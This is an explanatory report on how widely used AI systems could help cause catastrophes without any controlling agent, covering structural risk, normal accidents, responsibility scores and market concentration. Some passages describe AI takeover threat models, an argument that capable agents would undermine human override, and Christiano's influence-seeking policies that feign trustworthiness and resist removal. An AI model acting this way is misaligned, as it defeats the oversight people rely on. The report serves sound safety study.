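# Catastrophic risk from AI systems that have wide influence but no controlling agent

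## What does it mean for an AI system to have influence but not control?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can affect prices, elections or the running of a company without anyone planning it. Millions of people may use the same chatbot, and thousands of firms may build products on the same foundation model, a large AI model that serves as the base for many applications. If that model is biased or consistently misses something relevant, many decisions shift in the same direction at once. The combined effect may be one that no developer or user wanted.

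Most writing about AI and catastrophe concerns a person, group or AI system with a harmful aim, such as a terrorist with a capable chatbot, a government that uses AI to crush its opponents, or an AI system that pursues goals against its makers' wishes. But AI systems that many people rely on could also help cause a catastrophe even if no person or AI system is in control of events. Researchers disagree about how seriously to take this possibility, partly because "agent", "influence", "control" and "structural" each have more than one meaning.

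### Agents, influence and control

An agent, in the sense most useful here, is something that chooses actions in order to reach a goal. People are agents, and so are companies and some AI systems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines a goal as a desired state of the world, or a set of such states. It attributes desires from behaviour alone, so a corporation can want profits without feeling anything, and an AI system can have goals without being conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* also describes a very broad sense, in which anything that brings about a change in something else is an agent. That sense is less useful because it makes every AI model an agent, and even a falling rock, so there would be little point in asking whether anyone is steering.

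Influence is how much an outcome would change if a given system behaved differently. *Causation As Influence* (Lewis, 2000) shows why asking whether the outcome would have happened anyway is too crude a test. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Her throw broke the bottle, even though Billy's rock was right behind and would have broken it without her. Lewis therefore considers when and how the bottle breaks as well as whether it does, and treats dependence as a matter of degree. Even a distant planet's gravity affects the rock slightly, though too little to matter. Similarly, an AI model can have a large influence on a stock market crash that was coming anyway, without intending to, if it made the crash come a week sooner or go twice as deep.

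Control requires more than influence. Chin and colleagues define it as the ability to set attainable goals and then reliably achieve them, excluding results that would have happened anyway, such as the sunrise. An agent in control must be able to sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene, repeating these steps until it reaches the goal. It also needs what the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to counter the disturbances that its surroundings produce. For example, a manager who wants to keep an office building within two degrees of 20°C needs a thermometer, a rule for switching the heating on, and a boiler powerful enough for winter. Without the thermometer, the boiler still influences the temperature, but the manager no longer controls it.

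Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, uses ballistic trajectories to distinguish causation from control. A gunner causes a shell to land where it does but can't control it once it has left the barrel. People can also lose control without anyone else gaining it. Chin and colleagues point to AI-generated fake evidence overwhelming courts and fake submissions overwhelming research journals. Judges and editors then struggle to do their jobs, although no AI system has taken over a court or a journal.

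*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the opinions of 272 experts, defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on an equivalent scale. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of causing such an outcome between 2025 and 2030 if business goes on as usual. The financial threshold is low compared with the one for deaths. A 1% fall in American share prices destroys more than $100 billion on paper, so a 10% probability of catastrophe by this definition does not imply a 10% probability of mass death.

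Existential catastrophe is a much narrower category, limited to human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. A financial crash that wiped out a generation's savings could be catastrophic, but it would be existential only if humanity never recovered.

### Structure

Until about 2019, AI policy analysts mostly sorted the dangers of AI into two groups, misuse and accidents. Misuse means using AI for harmful ends, such as making deepfakes to disrupt an election. Accidents happen when a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend, such as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. They proposed adding a structural perspective, where structure means roughly the incentives, rules and dependencies within which agents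 act.

The misuse and accident perspectives bring to mind a change in one agent's behaviour, such as a thwarted crime or a more careful engineer, that would have made the harm much less likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe start instead from the many situations in which changing any one agent's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. They compare these to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) later explained in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that many people might set the avalanche off, so preventing it without changing the slope would require stopping every one of them.

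Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railway system of 1914. By then a double track could carry 60 trains a day, up from 12 at the time of the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, according to figures quoted in Derrick's *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*. General staffs spent years perfecting their timetables because, as The National Archives explains, everyone accepted that the first power to mobilise could strike first and might win before the other side was ready. On a prominent reading of the war's origins, these interlocking schedules made mobilisation an all-or-nothing decision that governments had to take fast. On this reading, the railways contributed to a war that many governments entered for defensive reasons, even though nobody misused the railways and they ran as designed.

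Zwetsloot and Dafoe add that scholars still dispute this reading, with good reason. The historian A. J. P. Taylor held that railway timetables imposed the war on Europe's statesmen. Derrick contrasts this with the view that the alliances caused the war and the railways were a catalyst. On 1 August 1914, a garbled telegram led the Kaiser to believe that Britain would keep France neutral, and he told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to march the whole army east against Russia. Moltke answered that it could not be done. Peter Tsouras (2013), writing for HistoryNet, recounts that Hermann von Staab, the head of the army's railway department, learned of Moltke's answer only after the war. Staab was outraged and published a book in 1925 to show how the department could have moved four armies east in ten days. If Staab was right, the timetables bound Germany largely because one man believed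 they did, and a different chief of staff might have changed the course of events. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's standard, that makes 1914 a doubtful case, though it still shows how a technology that works perfectly can narrow what leaders think possible.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe give examples of AI changing structure and of structure shaping what AI systems do. In the first, nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI-assisted analysis let one state locate another's missiles and submarines, both would have reason to escalate early in a crisis. A nuclear war could follow in which no AI system fired anything, though Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible that is. The second example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the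 crash, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They felt they had to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

The Uber crash was therefore an accident with structural causes. Clarke and Whittlestone conclude from such overlaps that structure is a perspective on risks, not a separate category of them. On their account, it makes no sense to ask what share of existential risk from AI is structural, but one can ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk. Not everyone agrees. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, calls the large majority of existential risk from AI structural, "like climate change". Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*,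 sorts structural risks into three groups, while holding that most AI risks have structural underpinnings. Clarke came to doubt whether the term was worth using, and wrote in a later comment that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture, and that the most important thing is to consider all of them.

More official documents use these categories with caveats. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides risks into misuse, malfunctions and "systemic risks" from widespread deployment, but warns that a risk may fall under several headings. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, including Dafoe, 2025) defines structural risks as harms from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems that changing only one person or system would not have prevented. It also says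 that its risk areas are not a categorisation. It leaves structural risks out of its safety plan, arguing that a developer can do little about problems that often require new norms or institutions. Most of these uses share the idea of a risk that arises from structure and would remain largely unchanged if any one agent behaved better.

### One wave of selling in four versions

An AI system's influence over an outcome is directed if some agent uses it to bring that outcome about, and undirected if nobody does. Influence is also concentrated if many decisions depend on a few systems or suppliers, and dispersed otherwise. A wave of share selling could result from any of the four combinations.

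| | Concentrated | Dispersed |
|---|---|---|
| **Directed** | The owner of a model that thousands of funds consult bets on falling prices, then alters the model so that it recommends selling. | Traders who use many different tools agree to sell at the same hour and drive the price down. |
| **Undirected** | Thousands of funds consult one model. After bad news it returns the same cautious recommendation to all of them, and each fund sells to protect its own clients. | Investors with different tools and advisers take fright separately, and an ordinary panic follows. |

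Catastrophe without a controlling agent belongs in the cell where influence is concentrated and undirected. That cell is full of agents with goals. The fund managers want to protect their clients and the supplier wants subscriptions; what nobody wants is the crash. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a small example that fits. Someone turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar: the person turned on the light intentionally but did not intend to alert anyone. In the same way a manager sells on purpose and deepens the crash without meaning to. So influence is directed or undirected only with respect to a particular outcome. The supplier steers its model towards advice that customers will pay for, while the model's effect on the market as a whole goes unsteered. (Whether the model itself needs a goal in order to do harm is a separate dispute.)

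Concentration is a matter of degree, and a count of suppliers can understate it. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) notes that when their actions replace human ones, the actions are often faster, and more correlated because the agents have similar training. Suppose the funds divide evenly between two suppliers whose models both recommend selling, and half the funds would be enough to start the crash. Changing only one of the models would then leave the crash more or less the same. Lewis calls such cases redundant causation, where the effect depends on neither cause alone, though one can still say that the combination caused it. Anyone who examined each model separately would find little influence in either. *How are AI agents used?* describes the structural risks of AI agents as mostly theoretical so far.

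### Does the supplier have control?

The supplier in the undirected case could have changed its model the day before the crash. If that ability counts as control, almost no AI system has wide influence without a controlling agent, because a company can alter almost every one.

Chin and colleagues' conditions suggest that the supplier usually does not control the model's effect on the market. It can retrain the model or shut it down, but it cannot choose the effects of doing so, and it has probably set no goal for share prices. It sees the questions that funds send in, but it may not see the trades that follow, let alone the trades of everyone who reacts to those. A retrained model can take weeks to test and release, while a sell-off can be over in an afternoon. Shutting the model down is quick, but the supplier would have to guess whether the thousands of funds that had relied on it would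 stop selling or sell faster.

A supplier that also ran a trading platform would have control, even if it never used it, because it could watch orders arrive, adjust the model's output within seconds, and test small changes until it learned how prices respond. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit to note that one party can have power over another simply by being able to control what the other does, whether or not it uses that ability. The supplier's influence would still be undirected, since nobody is using it to cause a crash, but only the supplier's restraint or inattention would keep it that way. The clearest cases of influence without control are therefore those in which nobody directs the influence or could easily begin to.

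What the supplier knows also matters. A commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's post borrowed a scale from law that runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to pure accident. If a company reads a warning about herd selling, releases the model unchanged and a crash follows, the company did not aim for the crash, but it would be hard to call it a pure accident.

The avalanche comparison also fits the supplier case imperfectly. When thousands of decisions depend on one model, a change to that model may greatly affect the risk, so the risk need not be structural in the sense that no single agent's behaviour would affect it. The pressures behind the risk may still be structural. If a supplier deliberately varied its advice between customers, it might lose business to a rival that gave everybody the single highest-scoring answer, and customers would then depend on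 the rival in the same way.

### How undirected influence differs from a takeover

Someone can later start directing influence that nobody directed at first. Customers come to rely on a model for ordinary commercial reasons, and then somebody notices how much depends on it. The supplier's own staff might learn from usage records that a small change in the model's output affects a great many orders. A government could compel the company to make such a change, or a hacker could make it secretly. Any of them would still need the missing parts of control, above all good information about how people respond, but customers would already depend on the model. Once someone was directing it, the selling wave would belong in the directed row of the table, even though customers were still using the product as before.

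An AI system with goals of its own might do the same. This possibility borders on AI takeover, which Bales defines as AI systems actively seizing power and disempowering humanity in doing so. The usual argument for takeover risk assumes that goal-driven systems will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. It also assumes that people will by then have handed AI systems a great deal of power, including in the economy and the armed forces. In a human power grab, a group of people uses AI to seize power and disempower everyone else. Both scenarios involve an agent that wants power and has reason to resist anyone who tries to take it back.

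Bales mentions but does not pursue another way people could be disempowered, meaning that they lose effective influence over the institutions that decide their future. As AI systems are used in more places, they might make the world so complex that people struggle to understand it or to shape what happens. This is close to what other researchers call gradual disempowerment, and it could happen without any agent taking control. Developers design access restrictions and tests for hidden goals with an adversary in mind, so these measures would probably do little to prevent it. Shah and colleagues think some technical work would still help, because if developers learn to train models towards any target they choose, governments can write rules for how those models should behave and expect companies to be able to follow them.

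## Can a system with no aim of its own help cause a catastrophe?

The argument that undirected influence could help cause a catastrophe has four premises:

1. A thing can raise the chance or the size of a harm without having goals.
2. An AI system can strongly influence a structure through its share of the decisions, its position or its speed.
3. Some structures turn small errors into large harms.
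4. Sometimes nobody can see or stop this in time.

All four have to be true of the same case. A chatbot that suggested dinner to half the world would influence a huge share of one kind of decision, but a bad recipe would spoil one meal, and the cook would find out within the hour. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that a machine need not be hostile or conscious to cause a catastrophe. It also argues that each step towards catastrophe needs separate evidence, because evidence for one step does not support the whole path.

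### Harm without a goal

Black ice has no goals, but it causes car crashes. The usual test of causation, which philosophers call counterfactual, doesn't mention goals. Under this test, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces the test back to David Hume. If a hospital's scheduling software books two operations into one theatre at the same time, and a patient who would otherwise have had surgery that day has to wait, the software caused the delay.

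The test fails when something else would have caused the same outcome, as Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy's had not. An AI supplier may be in Suzy's position. If a bank had not licensed one company's credit model, it might have licensed a rival's with the same blind spot and made the same bad loans. In 1973, David Lewis answered this problem by following the chain of events. Suppose one assassin shoots a dictator, and a second, seeing her fire, holds back. Once the bullet is in the air, the second assassin will no longer shoot, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on the assassin who fired it. Likewise, the bad loans depend on the scores the bank received, and those came from the model it licensed.

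Lewis also allowed for causes that only change the odds of an event. Suppose someone wires a bomb to a Geiger counter so that it explodes if the counter clicks often enough within ten minutes, and another person turns a dial that lowers the number of clicks needed. If the bomb goes off, turning the dial was a cause, even though the bomb might have gone off anyway. This version of his account suits catastrophes better, because nobody can show that a particular war or crash would not have happened without a particular technology.

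Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, apply a similar idea to existential catastrophe. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's term "existential risk factor", meaning something that may not itself threaten humanity's future but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond. A war between great powers is the standard example. They hypothesize that existing kinds of AI can also be risk factors, for instance by contributing to an arms race that discourages states from cooperating. They map the causal routes but do not estimate how much risk each adds.

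These tests still give no measure of how much each of many contributors matters. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, supply one. Their degree of responsibility for anything that helped cause an outcome is

1 / (1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before this contributor became decisive. Suppose a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0. One voter who switches sides changes nothing. If five others switched first, the count would stand at 6 to 5, and one more switch would reverse the result. So k is 5, and each of the eleven voters scores 1/6. If the candidate wins 6 to 5, any of the six can reverse the result alone, so k is 0 and each of them scores 1. The five on the losing side score 0, because they did not help cause the victory.

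By the same arithmetic, an AI model's score can rise when users converge on it. Suppose eleven funds each consult a different model, all the models recommend selling, and it takes six sellers to start a crash. Each model scores 1/6. Now suppose six of the funds share one model and the other five keep their own. The shared model scores 1, because different advice from it would leave only five sellers. The other five models drop to 0, because the crash now depends only on whether the six funds sell. The scores changed because of who uses each model, not because any model's goals changed or any model got worse.

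The score is awkward in some ways, partly because it ignores the size of each contribution. Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) considers one voter who controls 1,000 votes and another who controls a single vote, both backing the winner. If the large voter can split the votes, the small one still scores 1/2, because an even split would make the single vote decisive. Chockler and Halpern suggest a weighted version, which divides a contributor's weight by that weight plus the weight of whatever would have to change first. This gives the small voter 1/1,001. The score also depends on which imaginary cases are allowed. Suzy scores 1 for the broken bottle if one may suppose that Billy's well-aimed throw would have missed, and 1/2 otherwise. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. Their score leaves out intentions, so it does not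 settle who is legally or morally responsible.

### Share, position and speed

The model that six funds share is influential because it makes many of the decisions. A system that makes few decisions can be just as influential if many others have to wait for its output. If every doctor in a country had to pass an identity check by the same model to open a patient's record, a fault in that model would stop work in every hospital. Chockler and Halpern propose using their score to find such weak points. A component that scores 1 can bring a system down by itself, whereas a score of 1/3 means the system can survive two simultaneous failures.

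Speed has already caused damage on a small scale. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how crawlers, programs that gather text for training language models, competed to download data from small code-hosting websites and sent so many requests that some of the sites went down, as they might under a deliberate attack. People browsing at human speed would hardly have had this effect. Willis and colleagues expect similar trouble when many AI assistants share an online service, because the assistants will act too fast and too often for users to approve each action. The sites were small, though, so the case is poor evidence about how much damage speed could do to a bank or a power grid.

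### How small errors become large accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of such accidents after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, he attributes the meltdown to four failures. The staff could easily have handled any one of them. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Together they produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators made things worse by following their training, and over half of the core melted. Perrow thinks all of it could have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

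Perrow explains accidents like this by two properties of the system. The first is complex interaction, in which parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex. The second is tight coupling, which means there is little slack. Steps must follow a fixed order, nobody can pause the process, and substitutes are scarce. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when part of it fails, engineers at least understand what is happening. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so someone else can teach an absent lecturer's class, and a dean can reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant has both properties, so failures can combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow calls these accidents "normal" because nobody can prevent them entirely in such a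 system, even if they are rare.

Perrow suggests that global financial markets may belong on the list of risky systems, along with software failures. But he does not count Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* space shuttle or the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as normal accidents, because in each case people made large and avoidable mistakes. In his account, catastrophes also need bad luck. The gas leak at Bhopal in India killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. None became another Bhopal, because some other condition was missing, such as the right wind or a crowded neighbourhood without warning. Most errors in dangerous systems therefore stay small. But when an AI system makes millions of decisions a day, its errors have many more chances to coincide with the conditions for a catastrophe.

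Proponents of high reliability theory dispute that such accidents are inevitable. They argue that organisations can run hazardous systems safely through training, learning from experience and making safety a goal at every level. According to Perrow, the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on accidents and near misses in America's nuclear defence system and found high reliability theory inadequate. Sagan also argued that extra safety devices may do more harm than good. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies this research to AI, favours an engineering approach called systems safety. Designers look for hazardous states of the whole system, then either eliminate them or make sure that the system can recover. If this works, redesign can stop some structures from turning small errors into large harms.

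### Whether anyone can step in

A system without goals has no reason to resist correction, unlike the power-seeking systems in takeover scenarios. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that a sufficiently capable agent that regards its goal as settled has a reason to weaken people's power to override it, almost whatever the goal is, because an override could stop the agent from reaching that goal. A credit model has no such reason, and a bank that notices the harm can replace the model. So anyone who thinks undirected influence could be catastrophic has to explain why people who are free to fix the problem wouldn't fix it.

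One explanation is that they don't understand what they are seeing, like the operators at Three Mile Island. Perrow adds that risky systems are hard to organise, because tight coupling requires quick decisions from the centre, where managers can see the whole system, while unexpected interactions require decisions by people on the spot, who are the only ones likely to understand them. When thousands of firms rely on one model, there may be no centre, since each firm sees mainly its own decisions. People may also see the problem but have no safe way to act, like the supplier that might worsen a sell-off by switching off its model.

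These explanations work best for harms that unfold in minutes or hours. When a harm builds up over years, people have time to notice and respond, so the argument has to rely on something else, such as customers who can no longer do without the system. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that control can remain adequate even when AI capabilities grow faster than people's means of controlling them, because existing safeguards may have some margin to spare.

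### What AI adds to ordinary infrastructure

The argument also applies to electricity grids and payment networks, so it is not specific to AI. They have no aims, millions of people depend on them, and a local fault sometimes spreads. Perrow built his theory on infrastructure. AI adds to the problem if it makes more of the world complex and tightly coupled, which it could do through sameness, speed, adaptation and opacity.

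A backup can fail if it is too similar to the system it checks. A bank that uses one model to check another's decisions may get the same mistake twice if both products use the same foundation model. The risk depends on the kind of error. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split errors into bias, where a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, and variance, where its answers are inconsistent. They define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if every error repeats and 1 if none is systematic. They generally sampled each model's answer to a question at least 30 times, and found that errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took.

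This is mildly good news, since random errors do not push thousands of users in the same direction. But in one family of models, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. Organisations are likely to delegate short, routine judgements in bulk, and these may resemble the easy questions more than long tasks. Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

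Speed removes the slack that loosely coupled systems rely on. Adaptation creates feedback loops, which Perrow lists among the marks of a complex system. Unlike a bridge, which stays much the same however people drive over it, a recommendation algorithm learns from its users' preferences and also shapes them. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that users are also choosing among algorithms. An algorithm may therefore behave differently a year after its developer tested it. AI systems are also opaque. Engineers can usually work out why a transformer burned out, but Willis and colleagues observe that even the user of an AI assistant typically can't see what strategy it is following.

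Each of these properties is also found outside AI. Trading programs were fast long before language models existed. AI could also make some systems safer, for example by spotting a fault sooner than a person would. This report singles out AI because one product can have all four properties and be used in many industries at once.

### Agents, tasks and outcomes

Structures do not act by themselves. Funds sell shares, operators close valves and managers approve budgets, and "structure" is only a name for the arrangements among them. The argument holds as long as some outcomes do not depend on any one person's choice. In the 11 to 0 vote, people cast every ballot, but none of them could have changed the result alone. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes the same feature in insect colonies and financial markets, where patterns emerge without central control or design.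 In Perrow's purest cases, nobody did anything seriously wrong. Preventing the harm still means getting particular people to act differently. But Perrow complains that investigators generally blame the operators first, which makes better training seem sufficient when the system itself needs an overhaul.

Another difficulty is that many AI systems now have goals. AI agents can work on a piece of software for hours, choosing their own steps and correcting their mistakes. But an agent can have a goal for its task without having one for the overall outcome, and its influence is undirected as long as nobody is aiming at that outcome. Each crawler's task was to collect text. Taking the websites down was not part of that task and left the crawlers with nothing to collect. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes scenarios in which agents with ordinary jobs in electricity grids and social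 welfare create risks by interacting, although scenarios cannot show how often this would happen.

Hägele and colleagues expect future AI systems to cause occasional industrial accidents through unpredictable misbehaviour, and think they are less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal. If so, Perrow may be a better guide to AI failures than Clark. However, error-incoherence measures only the share of errors that are inconsistent, not how severe the errors are. A rare failure in which a capable system steadily pursues the wrong goal could still do more damage than many random failures.

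### Patterns that spread because they succeed

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a case between undirected influence and an AI system that sets out to take power. Machine learning tries a vast number of policies, or ways of behaving, and keeps those that score well. Some policies might seek influence, and these would also score well, because performing well in training is a way to gain influence later. Training would then keep them alongside policies that simply do the job, even though no developer had chosen them. Christiano thinks the same process could operate across a whole economy, as engineers adjust automated companies and keep whatever works. Human examples of influence-seeking patterns include corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth.

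Christiano does not know how often this would happen. Many different goals could make influence worth seeking, while the goal developers intend is a narrow target, so influence-seeking policies might be common. But training changes policies gradually, and a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. Once influence-seeking policies existed, they would be hard to remove. If people gave more responsibility to systems that seemed trustworthy, seeming trustworthy would become the best way to gain influence.

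Willis and colleagues simulated a simpler form of selection. Each of 512 users chose one of three language models and told it to be either selfish or public-spirited, and the models wrote strategies for three games. In one game, players either keep a unit of money or contribute it to a pot, which doubles and is shared equally. If everyone contributes, each player ends up with two units instead of one. But a player's own contribution returns only half a unit to them in a group of 4, and a thirty-second of a unit in a group of 64, so each player always earns more by keeping the money.

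After each set of games, every user compared results with another user picked at random and sometimes copied that user's choices. The pressure to copy success was mild, since a user copied an equally successful peer half the time and one with the largest possible advantage 73% of the time. Even so, after 2,000 rounds of copying in groups of 64, only 11% of users in the contribution game were still giving public-spirited instructions. Welfare in that game was 4% of the way from the worst possible result to the best, compared with 23% and 15% in the other two games. In groups of four, it was between 57% and 91%.

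Nobody in the simulation chose the poor result, though many users chose the selfish instructions that led to it. Willis and colleagues present the results as a sign of risk, not a forecast, because the players were anonymous and could not negotiate, and the users had no brand loyalty or switching costs. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) looks for similar selection among real AI agents. Such selection requires that agents affect one another, that their stored instructions change, and that success lets those instructions spread. Reports on a 2026 attack involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, describe agents exchanging attack techniques and coordinating. The paper considers this strong evidence that ideas can spread among agents by selection, but acknowledges that the reports do not suggest the agents fully copied themselves.

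In Christiano's scenario, the catastrophe begins much like one of Perrow's accidents. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack exposes some automated systems to conditions unlike those of their training, and they fail. Their failures disrupt other systems, and frightened people make matters worse. Christiano thinks the scenario differs from a normal accident because powerful influence-seeking systems remain afterwards and people probably can't get rid of them. A commenter on the post objected that its wording leads readers to overlook the military force that such systems would by then control. The ending would therefore be close to an AI takeover, although nobody would have directed the spread of these systems. Christiano presents it as a consequence of failing at intent alignment, which means getting AI systems to try to do what their users or owners want. The simulated assistants in Willis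 and colleagues' study did not have this defect, since they were selfish because their users had told them to be.

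## How can influence be measured when nobody is exercising it?

Chockler and Halpern's responsibility score is easiest to use after an event, when investigators know which funds sold and how many sellers it took to start the crash. A warning beforehand has to rely on what is visible in ordinary times, such as who supplies whom, how similarly the products behave, and who listens to whom. Researchers have a measure for each, and none depends on anyone's intentions.

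### How concentrated is the supply?

Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, H, which is the sum of the squared market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₘ²

Here m is the number of suppliers and each s is one supplier's share, as a fraction. A monopoly scores 1, and four equal suppliers score 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. If one of the four has 70% of the market and the others have 10% each, the score rises to 0.52, because squaring gives large suppliers extra weight. In a large market, H is also the probability that two customers picked at random use the same supplier.

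For AI chatbots, the measurement depends heavily on what is counted. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), a study of AI agents that manage people's investments, puts H at 0.66 for chatbot users. That figure comes from the web analytics company Statcounter, whose September 2026 data gave the leading chatbot 80.5%. Kohli calls these shares of usage, but Statcounter counts referrals, which are visits that reach a website through a link in a chatbot (*ChatGPT falls to all-time low*, 2026). The data omit anyone who asks a chatbot how to invest their savings and never clicks a link, as well as anyone who uses Grok, which does not pass on the information needed to count its referrals.

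Other ways of counting give lower figures. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) reports estimates of visits to the chatbots' own websites. In October 2026 ChatGPT had 56.6% of these visits, Google's Gemini 24.7% and Anthropic's Claude 11.7%, which makes H about 0.40. For phone apps, Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT's share had fallen to 45.3% by early 2026, while Gemini's had risen to 25.2%. H would be between 0.27 and 0.36, depending on how the other apps divide the rest.

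Businesses that build products on AI models form a separate market, for which Kohli estimates H at 0.28. The estimate uses spending shares of 40%, 27% and 21% for the three largest suppliers, reported by Menlo Ventures (2025), an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic. A survey by another investment firm, a16z, put OpenAI's share at about 56%, which alone would make H at least 0.31.

The market looks concentrated in all of these figures, but the highest is more than twice the lowest. Kohli points out that several consumer products run on the same underlying model, so counting them as rivals understates concentration. Momentic's figures, however, leave out Meta AI and the big Chinese assistants, and including them would lower every share.

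### Errors that do not average out

Even an accurate H would not show whether rival products make the same mistakes.

Suppose N systems each estimate the value of a company, and an investor takes the average. Let σ² be the variance of one system's error, which measures how widely its errors scatter. Let ρ be the average correlation between two systems' errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always move together. If all the systems are equally erratic, the variance of the average error is

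(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term comes from errors specific to each system. It shrinks as N grows, because one system's overestimate tends to cancel another's underestimate. The second term comes from errors the systems share. It does not contain N, so adding more systems does not reduce it. With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the variance is 1 for a single system, 0.75 for two, 0.55 for ten and just over 0.5 for a thousand. If the errors were unrelated, the variance for a thousand systems would be 0.001.

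Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, estimated this floor for language models making trading decisions. They gave seven models the same 64 scenarios, varying the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and the analysts' opinions. They averaged each model's decisions over five attempts, removed the part that the price gap explained, and compared what was left across all 21 pairs of models. A single model's variance was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.48, so diversifying across models could remove at most roughly half of the variance.

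The correlation was higher between more capable models, while sharing a developer made no significant difference. If this pattern is general, buying from several leading companies gives less variety than it appears to. But the evidence is thin, because each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent observations, and most of the models were small, cheap ones that leading systems now far outperform. Averaging five attempts also removes some of each model's randomness, which probably makes the models look more alike than their individual answers would.

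Ross and colleagues measured what they call "non-corrective" behaviour, meaning whatever does not respond to the gap between price and value. Such behaviour is not necessarily an error. If two models both buy because analysts are optimistic, that counts towards the correlation, even though buying may be sensible.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, reaches a related result without measuring any particular models. It proves that when a fleet of AI agents is built on one foundation model, the shared model puts a floor under the fleet's expected shortfall (the average loss in the worst cases), and that adding agents does not lower this floor. The paper's numbers are illustrative, so the proof establishes that a floor exists under its assumptions but not how high it is in practice.

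### Weight in a network

Both measures treat customers as separate people who each consult a supplier. People also listen to one another, so a system can influence someone who has never used it. The standard way to model this is named after the statistician Morris DeGroot. In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions they listen to:

p(t + 1) = T p(t)

Here p(t) is the list of everyone's opinions in round t, and T is a table of weights. The entry Tᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j's opinion, and each person's weights add up to 1. If opinions settle down to a consensus, it is a weighted average of the opinions people started with. The weights in that average are the influence weights, s, which also add up to 1 and satisfy

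sⱼ = s₁T₁ⱼ + s₂T₂ⱼ + … + sₙTₙⱼ

In words, a person's influence is the sum of their listeners' influence, with each listener counted according to how much attention they pay.

Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks*, give an example with three people, called Ana, Ben and Carla here. Ana listens equally to Ben and Carla, Ben listens only to Ana, and Carla listens only to Ben. Ben has two listeners and Ana has one, but her influence equals his because her listener is Ben, who gives her his full attention. Carla's only listener is Ana, who divides her attention equally, so Carla has half of Ana's influence. Their shares of the total influence are therefore 2/5 for Ana, 2/5 for Ben and 1/5 for Carla. Golub and Jackson note that Google's PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links they receive, works in a similar way.

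Suppose the three first value a share at $100, $200 and $300. After one round their opinions are $250, $100 and $200, and eventually they all settle on $180. If Carla had started $10 higher, the consensus would have been $2 higher. An influence weight therefore measures influence directly, while market share is only a proxy for it.

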